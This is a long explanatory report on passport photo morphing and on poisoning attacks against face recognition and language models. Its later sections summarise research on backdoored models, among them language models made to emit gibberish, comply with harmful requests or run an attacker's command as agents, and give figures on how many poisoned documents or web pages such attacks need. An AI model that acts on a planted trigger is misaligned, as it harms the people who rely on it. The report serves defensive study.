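The change on 1 May 2025 was less abrupt than the law suggests. The state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei was supposed to supply offices with PointID photo terminals, which it says applicants can use alone or with help from staff. The Bundesministerium des Innern und für Heimat's *Umstellung auf digitale Lichtbilder in Pass- und Ausweisdokumenten* (2025), a notice passed on by a municipality, said that deliveries would continue into the summer and that offices' computers would still be able to process paper photos, although the law no longer allowed them.

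There also seems to have been a formal grace period. In *BMI muss gezieltes Vorgehen gegen Privatwirtschaft beenden!*, the industry association DATABUND (2025) reports that a ministry circular of 31 March let offices accept paper photos in certain circumstances, initially until 31 July. DATABUND was campaigning against the ministry's approach, but the date fits the late deliveries.

Slides published by ICAO (2025) describe a country that issues around 14 million identity documents a year through some 11,000 municipalities, with no central database. Planners had to check by hand which offices existed and where. According to the slides, the plan as of November 2025 was to have about 9,000 terminals in place by the end of the year.

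The terminals received their security certificate on 18 February 2026, more than nine months after the rules took effect, according to a government answer published by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament. A program meant to make photos trustworthy therefore began with uncertified terminals, although they were not necessarily insecure.

The government's cost estimate from 2020 was simple. Equipping nearly every office would take about 9,500 devices and cost 171 million euros over five years. Offices would issue 57 million documents in that time. If half the applicants had their photo taken at the office and paid a fee of 6 euros, the income would be

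57 million × ½ × 6 euros = 171 million euros

so the fee would cover the whole cost. That is an average of 3 euros per document.

The ministry first intended 3.95 euros of each fee for Bundesdruckerei and 2.05 euros for the municipality. It later decided that the fee should pay for the work of municipal staff instead, according to *Verordnung zur Entlastung der Bundespolizei und der Verwaltung* (Bundesrat, 2025). The Bundesrat, parliament's upper house, complained that the ministry had not kept its promise to publish its fee calculations. It also held that the price of the documents themselves should cover the cost of equipping offices. Under that approach, applicants who go to a photographer would also help pay for the terminals.

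There is no official figure for how many morphs the rules have prevented. The rules may still be worth having because better photos make ordinary face recognition more reliable, even if morphs are rare. In some municipalities, up to 60 percent of the photos that offices had accepted did not meet the biometric requirements.

### Photographers, travel and competition

The strongest objection in Germany came from people who make a living from passport photos. The government assumed that offices would take about 5.5 million photos a year, for which applicants would otherwise have paid studios an average of 10 euros each. It counted this 55 million euros, less 33 million in fees, as savings for citizens, but the studios lose the full 55 million in sales. Their loss is probably even larger, because Bundesrat (2025) reports that offices now take most of the photos. Studios also faced new costs,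 which the government estimated at up to 300 euros each for equipment and about 50 cents per upload.

Letting applicants choose was meant to make the change less disruptive, but it gave up some security. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how many photographers would cooperate with criminals, which nobody has measured.

Manufacturers' complaints were about who should sell the cameras, which has little bearing on whether an official should supervise the photo. *Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass- und Ausweiswesen* (2020), from the technology association Bitkom, supported the aim of the draft law but objected that it would make the market less open. DATABUND accused the ministry of pushing municipalities toward Bundesdruckerei's terminals, even though parliament had wanted them to be free to buy from private suppliers. In Berlin, at least, some offices still use private suppliers'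 devices alongside PointID or instead of it.

Travel is a more serious problem in countries with few passport offices. Ngan and Grother suggest authorizing photographers closer to where people live. Travel is less of a problem in the European Union, where passports contain fingerprints and most applicants have to visit an office to give them. Taking the photo on the same visit adds a few minutes but no extra journey.

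### What ICAO and the EU leave to each country

ICAO's Doc 9303 makes a face image compulsory on an e-passport's chip and leaves fingerprints and irises optional. Its rules for the portrait cover features of the finished picture, such as pose, lighting, background and sharpness. States decide who takes it. A passport can therefore comply with ICAO's standard whether an official took the photo or the applicant supplied it.

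At a workshop described in Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks*, Renée Ong of the Dutch National Office for Identity Data pointed out that ICAO has also added an image quality field to its newer passport format. Border guards might not trust it. Ricardo Neisse of Frontex said that even EU member states hesitated to trust the quality assessment in his agency's own travel app. A high quality score wouldn't rule out a morph anyway, since a sharp, well-lit morph could score highly.

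National practice varies accordingly. Authorities in Norway and Sweden were already taking the photos themselves in 2019. Ireland lets people renew online with a coded photo, using encrypted technology from a private company, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. This spares applicants a trip to the passport office, but the authority has to trust the photo provider, as Germany does with its studios. Sources differ on Estonia. A German ministry FAQ reposted by the municipality of Hamm (Sieg) cites it as a country where photos are taken in government offices, while Venkatesh and colleagues found in 2020 that it accepted digital files for renewals. Both may be true if the rules differ for first applications.

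According to the same FAQ, EU rules recommend capturing the photo at the office. They evidently don't require it, since the German government judged its own mixed system compatible with EU law.

At ICAO's symposium in November 2025, Dutch interior ministry adviser Ong-de Jong (2025), in *The iMARS Project*, recommended phasing out printed photos in favor of supervised digital capture. She also wanted passport offices to search their records so that nobody can register twice, and to collect fingerprints or irises as well as faces. She advised against enrolling people by phone until the technology is mature and secure. Ngan and Grother are somewhat more permissive, and include a dedicated phone app among the lower-trust options if it can detect presentation and injection attacks.

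Supervised capture keeps the morph out of the passport. Fingerprints can expose the second traveler at a border that checks them, as they could have done with the Slovenian passports, but they do not keep the morph out. A search for duplicates helps least at a first application. Ong-de Jong also reported that training examiners reduces errors significantly, but the experiments by Kramer and colleagues do not justify that much optimism for high-quality morphs.

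Her slides include two methods of protecting the portrait after capture. One hides a message in the printed photo, and the other stores an embedding in a barcode. Both could help reveal a photo replaced after issue, but they would not expose a morph that the office had accepted, because they would be protecting the morph itself.

### NIST's advice on setting an alarm

Where applicants still supply the photo, the agency has to decide how readily its software should flag a photo as a possible morph. Ngan and Grother illustrate the choice with three scenarios.

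In the first, a passport agency believes morphs are rare and has a small review team. It sets a high threshold to keep daily false alarms within what the team can handle. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, Germany's 14 million documents a year would produce 140,000 false alarms, or about 13 per municipality. That workload is manageable, but a clerk who sees one alert a month would get little practice at judging them. A central team would gain more experience.

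The second scenario is an automated gate. Adding a morph detector means rejecting more honest travelers, so the operator might loosen the face recognition threshold slightly to compensate. According to the guide, this could let in more impostors. It would also let more morphs through the face comparison, so the detector has to catch enough of them to make up for the ones the gate would previously have stopped. Another option is to skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use live, attended enrollment.

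The third scenario is remote enrollment, where a low threshold makes sense because a flagged applicant can go to a staffed office instead. A low threshold also sends a larger number of honest applicants there, so this works only if an office is within reach.

### After the alarm

If single-image software flags an application photo, Ngan and Grother advise staff to look for visible flaws and check the information stored in the image file, such as the date, the location or the name of an editing program. Suspicious information can be useful evidence, though its absence proves little. For a renewal, staff should also compare the photo with the applicant's earlier ones. Ngan and Grother then recommend that the agency reject the application, keep the documents as possible evidence of fraud and ask for a new trusted photo.

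The agency can reject a flagged photo without proving that it is a morph. If the applicant comes in and an official takes a new photo, the passport will show one person, whether the first picture was a morph or just badly retouched. Most alerts are likely to be false, but an honest applicant loses only some time.

At a border, the passport already exists, so officers need to find out why the software raised an alert. The guide recommends taking the traveler aside and comparing scars, moles and ears with those in the passport photo. Officers should then take a second, high-quality live photo and compare three similarity scores. These invented examples show how the scores could help:

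| Photos compared | Traveler A | Traveler B |
|---|---|---|
| Passport photo and first live photo | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Passport photo and second live photo | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| First and second live photos | 0.93 | 0.86 |

For traveler B, the better photo removes most of the doubt, so poor lighting at the gate probably caused the alert. For traveler A, the two live photos match each other very well, but neither matches the passport photo. If the passport is only a year or two old, its photo may be a morph. If the passport is nine years old, aging could produce the same scores, and the officer would need other evidence, such as fingerprints.

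### When several checks agree

For application photos, the guide suggests combining four checks: a search of all past applicants, a face comparison with the applicant's earlier photos, single-image detection, and differential detection using the earlier photos. If all four indicate a morph, the agency may reject the application and require a new photo.

How much it helps to use several checks depends on the rule for combining their results. Suppose each check catches 60 percent of morphs and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine photos, and that the checks' errors are independent.

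| Rule | Morphs caught | Honest photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any check raises an alert | 97.4% | 18.5% |
| Act only if all four do | 13.0% | 0.0006% |

Neither rule would suit most passport offices. Requiring two or three alerts, or giving more weight to the better checks, would fall between the two.

But in practice the errors aren't independent. Three of the four checks compare the new photo with older ones, usually using similar face recognition technology. An honest applicant whose face has changed a lot in ten years could fail all three for the same reason. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than the table implies. At a first application there are no earlier photos of the applicant, so the only checks left are single-image detection and a search that is unlikely to help.

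### Ten more years of old photos

New capture rules don't change the photos in passports that people already hold. If a country issues ten-year passports at a steady rate and switches completely to trusted capture today, the share of valid passports with old-style photos after t years is

1 − t/10

Three years after the photo rules change, 70 percent of ten-year passports still have old-style photos, and after five years 50 percent do. At that rate, about 84 percent of German ten-year passports still had old-style photos in December 2026, 19 months after the law took effect. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the switch was gradual, or lower, because some offices were already taking photos themselves. A passport issued with a paper photo in July 2025 can remain valid until July 2035, nearly 15 years after parliament passed the law.

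Shorter validity periods slightly speed up the replacement of old-style documents. If a fifth of the documents issued each year last six years and the rest last ten, 67 percent of valid documents are still old-style after three years, compared with 70 percent if all last ten.

The risk may fall more slowly than the share of old photos. Germany announced the change more than four years in advance, so anyone planning an attack had plenty of time to apply under the old rules. Morphed passports could therefore be concentrated among those issued shortly before the deadline, which are also the last to expire.

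If gates are to skip morph detection for countries with attended enrollment, as suggested, they would have to consider when the state issued each passport and, in a mixed system like Germany's, who took the photo. Three years after such a country changed its rules, checking nationality alone would exempt all its passports, including the 70 percent with old-style photos.

Passport offices could find some of the old morphs at renewal. When the holder comes in for a new passport, the office takes a trusted photo and can compare it with the one from ten years earlier. The comparison is difficult because the person at the camera is the accomplice, whom the morph was made to resemble, and has aged in the meantime. It would also come too late to stop any border crossings on the old passport. But an office that compared the photos at every renewal and investigated the worst mismatches would be searching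 systematically for morphs among passports it has already issued, which no agency does now.

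## Experiments on poisoned templates and training data

A morph corrupts one record, so taking a trusted photo at renewal removes it. Adversaries have more opportunities in other systems, because some update their record of a person after each use, and all modern face recognition software learns from training data that someone had to collect. The table compares the three things an adversary might influence.

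| What the adversary influences | Whom it affects | How long the effect lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored reference, such as a passport photo | The authorities that rely on that passport | Until the passport expires or the state cancels it | A new passport with a trusted photo |
| A template that updates itself | The owner of one account or device | Until someone notices, possibly for years | Deleting the template and enrolling again |
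| The data that trains a model | Everyone who uses the model or whose face it checks | As long as the model stays in use | Retraining on clean data, or sometimes further clean training |

### Templates that update themselves

A template is the stored data against which a system compares a person, usually one or more embeddings. Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems add a new sample to the template when they recognize the owner. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) gives Apple's Face ID as an example. Updating saves the owner from enrolling again, but it also means that anyone the system accepts can alter the enrolled data and so influence whom it accepts next. The photo on a passport chip can't change in this way, because altering it would invalidate the state's signature.

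Lovisotto and colleagues tested whether a stranger could use these updates to gain lasting access to another person's account. Their attacker had one photo of the victim but could not see or edit the stored template. The researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, using photos of 400 people, three recognition networks and several rules for comparing a new photo with the template. An attack succeeded if the system came to accept at least half of the attacker's own unaltered photos.

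When the attacker knew which network the system used, between 71 and 100 percent of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. The success rate after a single attempt ranged from 1 to 98 percent, depending on the comparison rule. The most vulnerable rule compared a new photo only with the closest sample in the template, so one bad sample could be enough. When the attacker had to prepare on a different network, the success rate dropped to around 15 percent.

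In most of these tests the system went on recognizing the owner and rejecting other strangers about as well as before, so the owner would have no reason to suspect anything. The attacker would keep access until somebody deleted the template. But the experiment used stored photos, not live captures on a real device, and the researchers acknowledge that the attack needs finer control than ordinary impersonation.

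The proposed defense compares the directions in which updates move the template. Ordinary changes, such as different lighting or a turned head, should move it in varying directions, while an attacker has to keep moving it toward one particular face. Suppose two ordinary updates differ from the template by (0.10, 0.02) and (−0.03, 0.10). The cosine of the angle between these differences is about −0.09, so they are nearly perpendicular. Two updates from an attacker might differ from the template by (0.10, 0.02) and (0.10, 0.03), which gives a cosine above 0.99. The system would discard updates whose directions agree this closely.

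Lovisotto and colleagues compared the attacks with more than 1.1 million legitimate updates. The defense detected over 99 percent of attacks by the second update, when the system accepted fewer than 6 percent of the attacker's photos. The equal error rate was 4 to 8 percent for changes in age, pose and facial hair, and 11 to 15 percent for glasses, because sunglasses in particular shift a face's embedding in a consistent direction. A false alarm does little harm, since the owner only loses an update. The test did not include attackers who knew about the defense and tried to get around it.

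Fingerprint systems can also be poisoned. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of biometric authentication, describes an attack on self-updating systems that reduced their performance by about 43 percent. The poisoned updates made the systems less reliable, which an owner would probably notice sooner than they would notice a hidden second user.

### Backdoors in face recognition models

An adversary who can influence training data can cause misidentifications without altering anyone's template. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early demonstration with networks that identified which of 1,283 people appeared in a photo. The researchers added five poisoned images (0.0008 percent) to a training set of about 600,000, and in all ten trials the network identified photos of one person as somebody else.

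A broader backdoor, which could let different people pass as the same target, needed about 50 images and worked around 90 percent of the time in the better cases. Another version used a similar number of images but worked only about 7 percent of the time. A buyer who checked only accuracy on ordinary photos would not have noticed the poisoning, because the poisoned networks in these tests identified people correctly about 97 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 97.83 percent for a clean network.

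These networks recognized a fixed list of people, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a border gate, which compares embeddings of travelers its software has never seen. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes later work that put a "master key" backdoor into the part of a network that produces embeddings, which is closer to what a gate uses. But it also calls such attacks "far from feasible" in practice, because outsiders rarely know what software a system uses and cannot change its training data. Chen and colleagues had an insider in mind, such as a member of the team that collects the photos. The objection is convincing for an outsider but less so for an employee or a data supplier.

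Software that detects masks and screens is also trained on examples, and a backdoor planted through that training data could let a false face through before any comparison takes place. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) calls research on this "notably limited."

Replacing the software at a gate removes any backdoor in it. An operator who wants to keep a poisoned model can retrain it or remove parts of the network, but *From Detection to Correction* (2025) notes that these methods are used only after the damage is done and require a lot of computation in large systems.

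### Could an outsider reach the training data?

Much of the early research assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do so. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions or names attached. Developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later, and an address may by then lead to a different picture from the one the curator saw.

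The researchers estimated how much of each collection an outsider could control for a given sum. For 60 dollars, an outsider could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images. Three of the collections they studied contain faces. For 1,000 dollars, an outsider could have controlled at least 0.17 percent of VGG Face, 0.32 percent of PubFig and 0.61 percent of FaceScrub, or roughly 4,400, 190 and 610 images.

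Each of those numbers is larger than the 50 or so images in the 2017 experiment. However, Chen and colleagues also chose the name attached to each poisoned image, while the outsider in the 2023 study could change only the picture. To test whether changing the pictures alone was enough, Carlini and colleagues altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, of a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

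The researchers did not poison any public data. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone else had, and found none. This is mildly reassuring, but they looked for only one kind of attack and no longer had the original LAION-400M images for comparison.

### 250 documents

Language models raise the same question on a larger scale, because they learn from text collected across the web. During pretraining, a model first learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples to make it a useful assistant. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

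In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that used a fixed number of poisoned documents. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1 percent. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when a particular trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

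The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled output, and the poisoned models ended training with increases of more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. If N is the number of poisoned documents, L their average length and D the total number of training tokens, the poisoned share is

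N × L / D

With N fixed, the share falls as D grows. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need to keep the share the same as for the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
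| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

250 poisoned documents were enough to attack both the smallest model and the largest, which was trained on almost 22 times as much text. Success therefore did not depend on the poisoned share of the training data. If it had, developers would gain some protection by training on more text. Larger training sets may even help an attacker, because they draw on more sources.

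The number of poisoned documents needed is best described as near-constant, because the researchers tested only 100, 250 and 500. The true threshold could rise from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without changing the results. That increase would still be far smaller than the 22-fold increase required if an attacker had to poison a constant share of the training data.

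It isn't clear why dilution matters so little. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken a model's learned response to the trigger.

### How far the finding extends

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviors. They continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned two assistants to comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the success rate.

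Other researchers have since reported similar results for fine-tuning, but with different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold near 50 poisoned examples for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that made an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, take a hidden action. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more. 750 examples weren't enough even when they made up 49 percent of the data.

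These results support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but they don't show that 250 is the number needed in every case. That number seems to depend on what the model has to learn, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior to learn.

Nor does the pattern necessarily hold for every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text, with no trigger involved. They used larger poisoned shares than backdoor researchers do and found that the damage Δ, the relative increase in perplexity, followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

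Δ ≈ C × ε^a

In a simple model of training, the exponent a would be 2. A model trained on clean data sits at a smooth minimum of the error, where small changes to the model raise the error very little. Poison moves the model by a distance proportional to the poisoned share ε, and the error grows with the square of that distance, so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. The exponents in the real training runs were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples that carry much of the useful information, and show that a simplified model with such data produces fractional exponents. Their study wasn't designed to separate the effect of the poisoned share from that of the number of poisoned examples, but more clean data may well help against general damage even if it does little against a backdoor.

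### Getting into the data and surviving further training

Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves. They did not test whether an outsider could get 250 documents past a developer's filters, or whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at different rates in different runs. Souly and colleagues described earlier evidence on whether backdoors persist as inconclusive.

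Two studies from 2026 address these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to other people's web pages ends up in training data. In their sample, 3.4 percent of pages carried such text. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 percent of it, and 5.5 percent of that passed a publicly documented set of filters. The chance for a randomly chosen page is therefore

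0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, getting 250 texts into the data would mean trying about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for someone with automated tools. But their texts averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would total fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the 2025 experiment. Nobody has shown that so little text would be enough. The estimate of 190,000 pages also comes from simulations, because a live test could have harmed real websites. A developer with different filters might keep more or less of the text.

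They then trained models on text poisoned to favor one company over a competitor. The table shows how many percentage points this added to a model's preference for that company when the poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
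| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

After pretraining, models of every size had a similar bias, but fine-tuning removed most of it, especially in the larger models. In the largest model, the remaining bias was about the same whether 0.001 or 0.1 percent of the data had been poisoned, so part of it may be noise.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with model size. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then put each model through three more stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command. With one kind of trigger, the backdoor worked on 13.1 percent of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. With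 another kind, it worked on only 10.5 percent in the largest model.

In those figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent with an 8 percent chance of running it on each attempt would also reach about 93 percent, if the attempts were independent. Even that 8 percent rate would be alarming in software that people use many times a day, but a score of 93 percent doesn't mean that the agent obeyed on nine out of ten attempts.

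The dose was also far larger than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1 percent came to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, the backdoor with the weaker trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment. A backdoor that still runs a command after several stages of clean training is evidently much harder to instill than one that produces gibberish, at least with that trigger. Because all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, we can't tell from the study whether the number of documents or their share decided the outcome.

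The two studies' results differ on whether clean training protects larger models better, possibly because they tested different behaviors. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can correct a general preference because the preference affects many ordinary answers. Clean examples may never affect a backdoor, however, since it stays inactive unless its trigger appears. Neither study tested models close to the size of today's largest, and Hu and colleagues assumed that the poisoned documents had already reached the training data.

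### Are there already morphs in face datasets?

Face datasets could also contain morphs that nobody added to poison a model. Jonathan Boyle of the University of Reading raised this concern on behalf of EINSTEIN, a European research project on identity documents. Biometric Update's *EU research projects target face morph attacks threatening border, identity systems* reports him saying that, in an ideal world, developers would run single-image morph detection on existing data to make sure morphs hadn't already corrupted it. The article calls this impractical and gives no count of morphs found. The concern is reasonable because some passport offices have accepted morphs, but that doesn't show that any particular dataset contains them.

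Such a search would raise many false alarms, as it would at a border, and nobody could settle most of them without a second, trusted photo of each person.

The well-known UNCW-MORPH collection has more than 55,000 photos of over 13,000 people, taken between 2003 and 2007. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) points out that, despite the name, all of them are bona fide (not morphed).

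If morphs turn up, the harm will depend on how people use the dataset. Each morph in a passport archive is a false reference for a real person. A few morphs would probably do little harm in the training data of a face recognition model, because large networks tolerate random errors well, as Carlini and colleagues note, and unrelated morphs share no signal that could act as a trigger.

Morph detectors are more exposed, because a morph labeled as a bona fide photo trains them to accept similar morphs. In a test set, the same error makes a good detector look worse, because correctly flagging the morph counts as a false alarm. MAD22 has so few bona fide photos that even one such error would noticeably change the measured false alarm rate.

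## What passport security does and does not teach about defending training data

A passport office and a language model developer both turn material from outsiders into something other people rely on. The passport evidence suggests five lessons for doing this safely: controlling the source, not treating a signature as proof of truth, testing detectors on hidden attacks, finding a trusted second source, and planning for bad material that has already been accepted. Some of these lessons apply to training data much better than others because the two jobs differ in important ways.

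### How far apart the two problems are

A passport office gets one photo from a named person, whom it can call back, turn away or report to the police. A model developer collects text from strangers. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion training tokens. If documents averaged 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, that would be about 6.5 billion documents. Spending a minute on each would take one person more than 60,000 working years.

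A morph corrupts one passport, but poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the resulting model. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warns that bad data can also compromise later models built on the first one.

Border authorities can verify a traveler's identity with a new photo because the traveler is standing in front of the camera. Most web text can't be checked this way, since no second measurement can show what, for example, an anonymous product review should have said.

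A developer filtering training data can tolerate more false alarms than an airport checking passports. Wrongly rejecting an honest traveler causes a delay and a complaint, but wrongly discarding a clean document does almost no harm when there are billions more. A developer could accept a filter that threw away a tenth of all clean text, an error rate no airport would accept at its passport gates.

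The comparison between the two fields is an inference. Specialists in machine learning had, however, already reached some of the same conclusions on their own:

| Lesson | In the machine learning literature | Inference from passports |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the source beats inspecting the data afterward | NSA and NIST recommend doing both | Ranking source control first |
| A signature proves integrity, not truth | NSA makes this point about signed credentials | Only the comparison |
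| Detectors need tests on hidden and unfamiliar attacks | A US government program tested backdoor detectors on hidden models | Only the comparison |
| A trusted second source helps | Researchers use clean reference data and models | Treating these as a substitute for a live photo |
| Plan for records already accepted | Researchers study tracing, retraining and unlearning | Treating models in use like passports that have yet to expire |

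### Controlling the source

Applicants can't alter a passport photo they never handle, whereas one of the leading detectors in NIST's tests would still miss about 28 percent of morphs. The nearest equivalent to keeping the photo out of applicants' hands is for a developer to collect data from known sources and record where each item came from. NSA recommends both, and wants the record kept in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can change an item's history unnoticed.

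Defenders can also control the source by changing a procedure. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so vandals can make an edit just before a copy, too late for volunteers to correct it. The NSA cites an estimate that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. The agency suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until reviewers have looked at them. Both measures give volunteers more time, although volunteers could still miss subtle edits.

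Three real incidents listed by NIST offer some support for this lesson. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware to the scanning service VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify the whole ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. These cases show what can happen when a developer has little control over the source of its data. They don't show how much poisoning a provenance ledger would prevent, and neither NSA nor NIST gives figures for this.

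The evidence against relying on inspection is better. NIST notes that methods for cleaning training data work best when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, though they made up a tiny share of the training data. The NSA calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor."

NSA's advice to outnumber a few poisoned examples by adding more clean data now looks doubtful. Adding clean data might limit general damage to a model, but it did little to stop a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests.

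Filters do make an attack more expensive. If a filter removes a share f of the poisoned documents, the number that an attacker has to place in order to leave 250 is

250 / (1 − f)

That comes to 2,500 documents for a filter that catches 90 percent, and 25,000 for one that catches 99 percent. A passport office that caught 90 percent of morphs would do far better than this suggests, because nine in ten accomplices would be caught with their own names on the application. If a filter drops an anonymous author's page, the author loses nothing and can try again.

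Controlling the source is difficult mainly because large models get much of their breadth from text that nobody controls. The NSA advises organizations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. Few developers of general-purpose models could follow that advice and still have enough text. A provenance record shows which website a passage came from, but not necessarily who wrote it. Graf and colleagues studied text that outsiders add to other people's pages, and a ledger would list that text under the site's own name.

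The lesson fits fine-tuning much better. The largest fine-tuning sets in Souly and colleagues' tests had about 100,000 examples, which one person could read in a year by spending a minute on each. A developer can also know who wrote them. The comparison with a passport counter is still imperfect, because developers often hire many people to write and rate examples, and NIST lists those contributions as another route for poisoning.

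### What a hash or signature proves

The signature on a passport chip shows that nobody has changed the photo since the state issued the passport, but it is just as valid when the photo is a morph. A similar tool for datasets is the cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. NSA and NIST both want publishers to supply a hash for each item, so that anyone who downloads the item can check that it hasn't changed. NSA adds that developers should discard whatever fails the check.

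Checking each picture against a recorded hash is a good defense against the weakness that Carlini and colleagues studied, in which a web address in a published list later leads to a different picture. It does nothing about a picture that was already poisoned when the curator added it, because that picture will always match its hash.

Content credentials go further by attaching signed information to a photo or other file, recording who made it, with what tools, and how people have edited it since. The NSA quotes a warning that this information alone can't show whether the content is "true." Passport chips have almost exactly the same limit, but the point already appears in the literature without the passport analogy.

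Hashes are still useful because they check integrity, which an attacker breaks by swapping the picture behind a listed web address. Hashes will also fail to match when a website merely recompresses its pictures, so the developer loses some clean data, but as with filters, developers can tolerate some loss.

A bigger problem is that much web data has no original to protect. The state signs a final version of a passport when issuing it, but a web page may change every day for legitimate reasons. NSA points out that crawled collections have neither a trusted curator nor an original version to hash. The developer can sign the text after collecting it, which protects it from tampering in storage. But that signature would give less assurance than a passport's, because the state at least had a chance to look at the applicant.

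### Testing scanners on hidden backdoors

Morph detectors that did very well on familiar morphs often did badly on unfamiliar ones. Backdoor scanners, which examine a finished model for signs of poisoning, have shown the same weakness.

The largest hidden test of such scanners was TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure much like NIST's test of morph detectors, but with hidden models instead of photos. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the program, roughly half of them with backdoors.

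In a February 2021 round with image classifiers, only two teams had scanners good enough for the evaluators' later analysis. Those scanners had average areas under the curve of about 0.90 and 0.91, meaning that, given one poisoned model and one clean one, they would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about nine times in ten. That is far better than guessing, but the measure doesn't capture how many false alarms a scanner would raise at a usable threshold.

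False alarms were a major problem throughout the program. A badly trained model makes mistakes that can look like the work of a backdoor. Models also develop what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, shortcuts they learn from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. Scanners tended to overfit to the models they were trained on, and techniques that worked on image classifiers often failed on language software until developers substantially reworked them.

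Large language models were the hardest case, but they made up only 194 of the program's 19,264 models, or 1 percent, and none had more than 9 billion parameters. One round had only 12 hidden test models, so each mistake raised the error rate by more than eight percentage points.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 language models with backdoors, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tried to recover each one's trigger. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually improving a guess never found one, and instead found general ways around a model's safety training.

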